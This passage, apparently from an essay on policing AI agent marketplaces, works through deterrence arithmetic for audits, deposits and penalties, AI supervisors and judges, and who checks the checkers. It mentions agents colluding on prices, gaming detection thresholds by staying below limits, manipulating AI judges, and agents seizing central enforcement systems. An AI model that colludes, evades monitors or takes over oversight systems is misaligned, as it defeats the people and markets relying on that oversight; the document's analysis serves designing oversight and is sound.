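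Several layers may well share a weakness because they rely on AI judgements. For example, an agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An AI judge might also decide whether an agent had completed a complicated task and should be paid. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that these judges would need protection from manipulation, and that many of their proposed measures still need to be developed.

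### When an audit deters

A deposit deters a violation only if the agent or its owner expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose a violation yields a gain *g*, and an audit takes place with probability *a* and detects the violation with probability *d*. A violator who is caught forfeits the gain and pays a penalty *P*.

The chance of being caught is *a* × *d*, so the expected profit from the violation is

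(1 − *ad*) × *g* − *ad* × *P*.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

*a* ≥ *g* / (*d* × (*g* + *P*)).

If a violator gains $100, the penalty is $900 and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the market has to audit at least 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 20% of transactions. The table shows how this share changes with the penalty and the quality of the audit.

| Penalty | Violations an audit detects | Transactions to audit |
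|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | 50% | 10% |
| $900 | 50% | 20% |
| $900 | 25% | 40% |
| $400 | 50% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 100% |

At a penalty of $100, the market has to audit everything to deter violations. At $99, even auditing everything isn't enough, because a violator has a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 50% chance of losing $99.

Ruan and Zhang use a similar condition, except that the violator keeps the gain even when caught. With a 20% audit rate and 50% detection, the violator would therefore have to lose a deposit of more than $1,000, rather than forfeit the gain and pay a $900 penalty.

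The formula also shows that a ban on tacit collusion would be hard to enforce. Each supplier that charges $9 for bearings earns an extra $1,500 a week, or $78,000 a year. If the marketplace investigated 20% of suppliers once a year and caught half of the violators it investigated, the penalty would have to be nine times the gain, or $702,000. That is three times the supplier's annual sales of $234,000, and a small firm might go bankrupt instead of paying it. Investigating 20% of suppliers each week would reduce the gain to one week's $1,500 and the necessary penalty to $13,500.

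Large penalties can harm honest firms if auditors make mistakes. Suppose a market audits 20% of transactions and wrongly finds a violation in 1% of the honest ones it audits. A firm that makes 1,000 honest purchases a year would face about two wrongful penalties of $900 each. A market that relies on large penalties therefore needs a way for firms to appeal.

### Who has to feel the penalty

The deterrence formula assumes that somebody weighs the gain against the penalty, but losing money doesn't necessarily deter an agent. If a market takes $900 from its account, the same model may start the next day with the same instructions and do it again.

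The owner can respond to penalties by tightening the agent's limits, choosing a better model or taking the agent out of the market. Penalties can therefore reduce even honest mistakes, which they cannot deter directly. With a $900 penalty, a 20% audit rate and 50% detection, each mistake costs the owner an expected $90. If the agent makes 50 such mistakes a year, the owner should be willing to pay up to $4,500 a year for an agent that makes none.

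A small firm that rents its agent from a software company may be unable to fix the agent after a violation. The penalty then has to reach the developer, either through the law or through a contract that lets the firm recover its losses. Otherwise the firm can only switch to another product, which may run on the same model. Registering a human principal for each agent helps a court find someone to penalize, but that person may be unable to prevent the next violation.

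An owner can also decide that the financial penalty is worth paying. Ruan and Zhang admit that their system can't stop an owner who does this, at least until the panel freezes all of that owner's agents.

### Paying a supervisor to look carefully

Detection also takes an auditor time or computing power in each case. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a firm that rewards a team of agents according to an imprecise measure of their total output. The measure becomes less precise as the team grows. The firm can use a fixed automatic measure or employ an AI supervisor, which can make the measure more precise but will do so only if its own reward depends on the result.

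Ray proves that a firm should use a smaller team when performance is harder to measure. A supervisor is worthwhile only if it lets the firm run a sufficiently larger team. In one version of the model, where measurement error grows with the square of team size, the supervised team must be more than twice as large as the unsupervised one. If the best team size is 10 without a supervisor and 32 with one, the supervisor is worth having. If the underlying error variance then quadruples, the best sizes fall to 5 and 8, and the firm does better without the supervisor.

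This result is purely theoretical and assumes that agents dislike uncertain rewards. Ray suggests that an agent might avoid risk because a low payment could exhaust its computing budget, but today's purchasing agents don't generally work for wages. The model also assumes that a supervisor might neglect its work but would never take a bribe or hide a violation. Within these limits, the result suggests that when an agent's work is very hard to judge, using fewer agents may be better than adding a supervisor.

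### Who supervises the supervisors

If an audit agent starts missing violations, *d* falls and the market's penalties may stop deterring anyone. The agent's reports won't reveal this, so a person or another system has to check the agent.

A second layer of AI could review the first, but it would need more computing power and access to the same confidential records. The top layer would still have no supervisor, and both layers might make the same mistakes. Supporters reply that an overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. Gupta argues that simple audit agents with narrow tasks are harder to manipulate. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, but say researchers need to learn more about whether this is safe.

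Rival auditors would have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but the market would pay for some work twice and show its records to more companies. Competition could also make auditing worse if each firm chose its own auditor, because a lenient auditor would attract more customers. Tomašev and colleagues favour a version in which private auditors and insurers need a licence and compete to meet public safety goals. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be strict. This is a good answer to accidents that lead to claims, but a weaker one to collusion, because customers may never know that they have overpaid.

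People could inspect a random sample of the supervisor's decisions to measure its error rate without relying on the supervisor to choose the cases. Checking 100 approvals a day at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours a day, or two full-time staff. Over 20 working days, they would check 2,000 approvals. If 1% of all approvals were wrong, the sample would contain about 20 bad ones, enough to show that the supervisor had a problem. A sample this small would probably miss a single ruinous contract.

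Fixed rules take few resources to run, and no one can change their results by arguing. But people have to write and update them, and the rules miss anything the software can't measure. In AgentCity, for example, a contract with a hidden backdoor could pass every automatic check because its structure and figures would be correct. Ruan and Zhang reply that the rules make violations impossible, rather than just punishable, in the areas they cover.

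Proposals differ on secrecy. Ruan and Zhang want rules to be public so that people can check them. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below the limit. A market could address both concerns by publishing what it forbids, such as coordinated pricing, and keeping its detection methods secret. It would still have to show a penalised owner the evidence, or the owner couldn't appeal.

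A sensible system would combine fixed rules for amounts and permissions, AI auditors for harder judgements, and random human inspections to measure how well the auditors work. Rival auditors seem most useful in large markets, where the extra cost is small compared with the possible losses.

### The power of whoever runs the police

A policing agent with the power to freeze traders can use it on honest traders as well as dishonest ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take control of the central systems that enforce safety and then disable them or use them as weapons. They see a tension between central enforcement and an open market, but they don't explain how to keep the enforcers accountable.

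AgentCity's separation of powers only partly solves this. Agents can't change the conditions for freezing an account. But the Override Panel can judge cases, impose penalties and amend the constitution, so four members of a five-person panel might be able to change a rule and then punish someone under it. Confiscated deposits also go into the treasury, which runs a deficit under the default settings, so the people who manage the system may be tempted to find more violations. Paying the deposits to victims, or to a fund outside the market's control, would remove that temptation.

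A marketplace that sells its own products has an even clearer conflict of interest. Suppose it sells bearings and competes with a supplier that sells 100 boxes a day at a profit of $3 each. If the marketplace freezes the supplier's agent for two days on a false suspicion, the supplier loses $600 in profit, and the marketplace can fill the orders for those 200 boxes itself. The marketplace also sees every rival's prices, because its policing agents need them to look for collusion.

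The supplier would be better protected if freezes ended automatically after a few hours unless an independent person extended them, and if the marketplace had to compensate firms it froze by mistake. The marketplace could also face penalties for abusing its power. If it gains $600 from an abusive freeze, and an outside regulator reviews 20% of freezes and recognises half of the abuses among them, the deterrence formula gives a minimum penalty of $5,400 for each abuse caught. The regulator would need its own access to the records, since a marketplace that chose which freezes to disclose could leave out the abusive ones.
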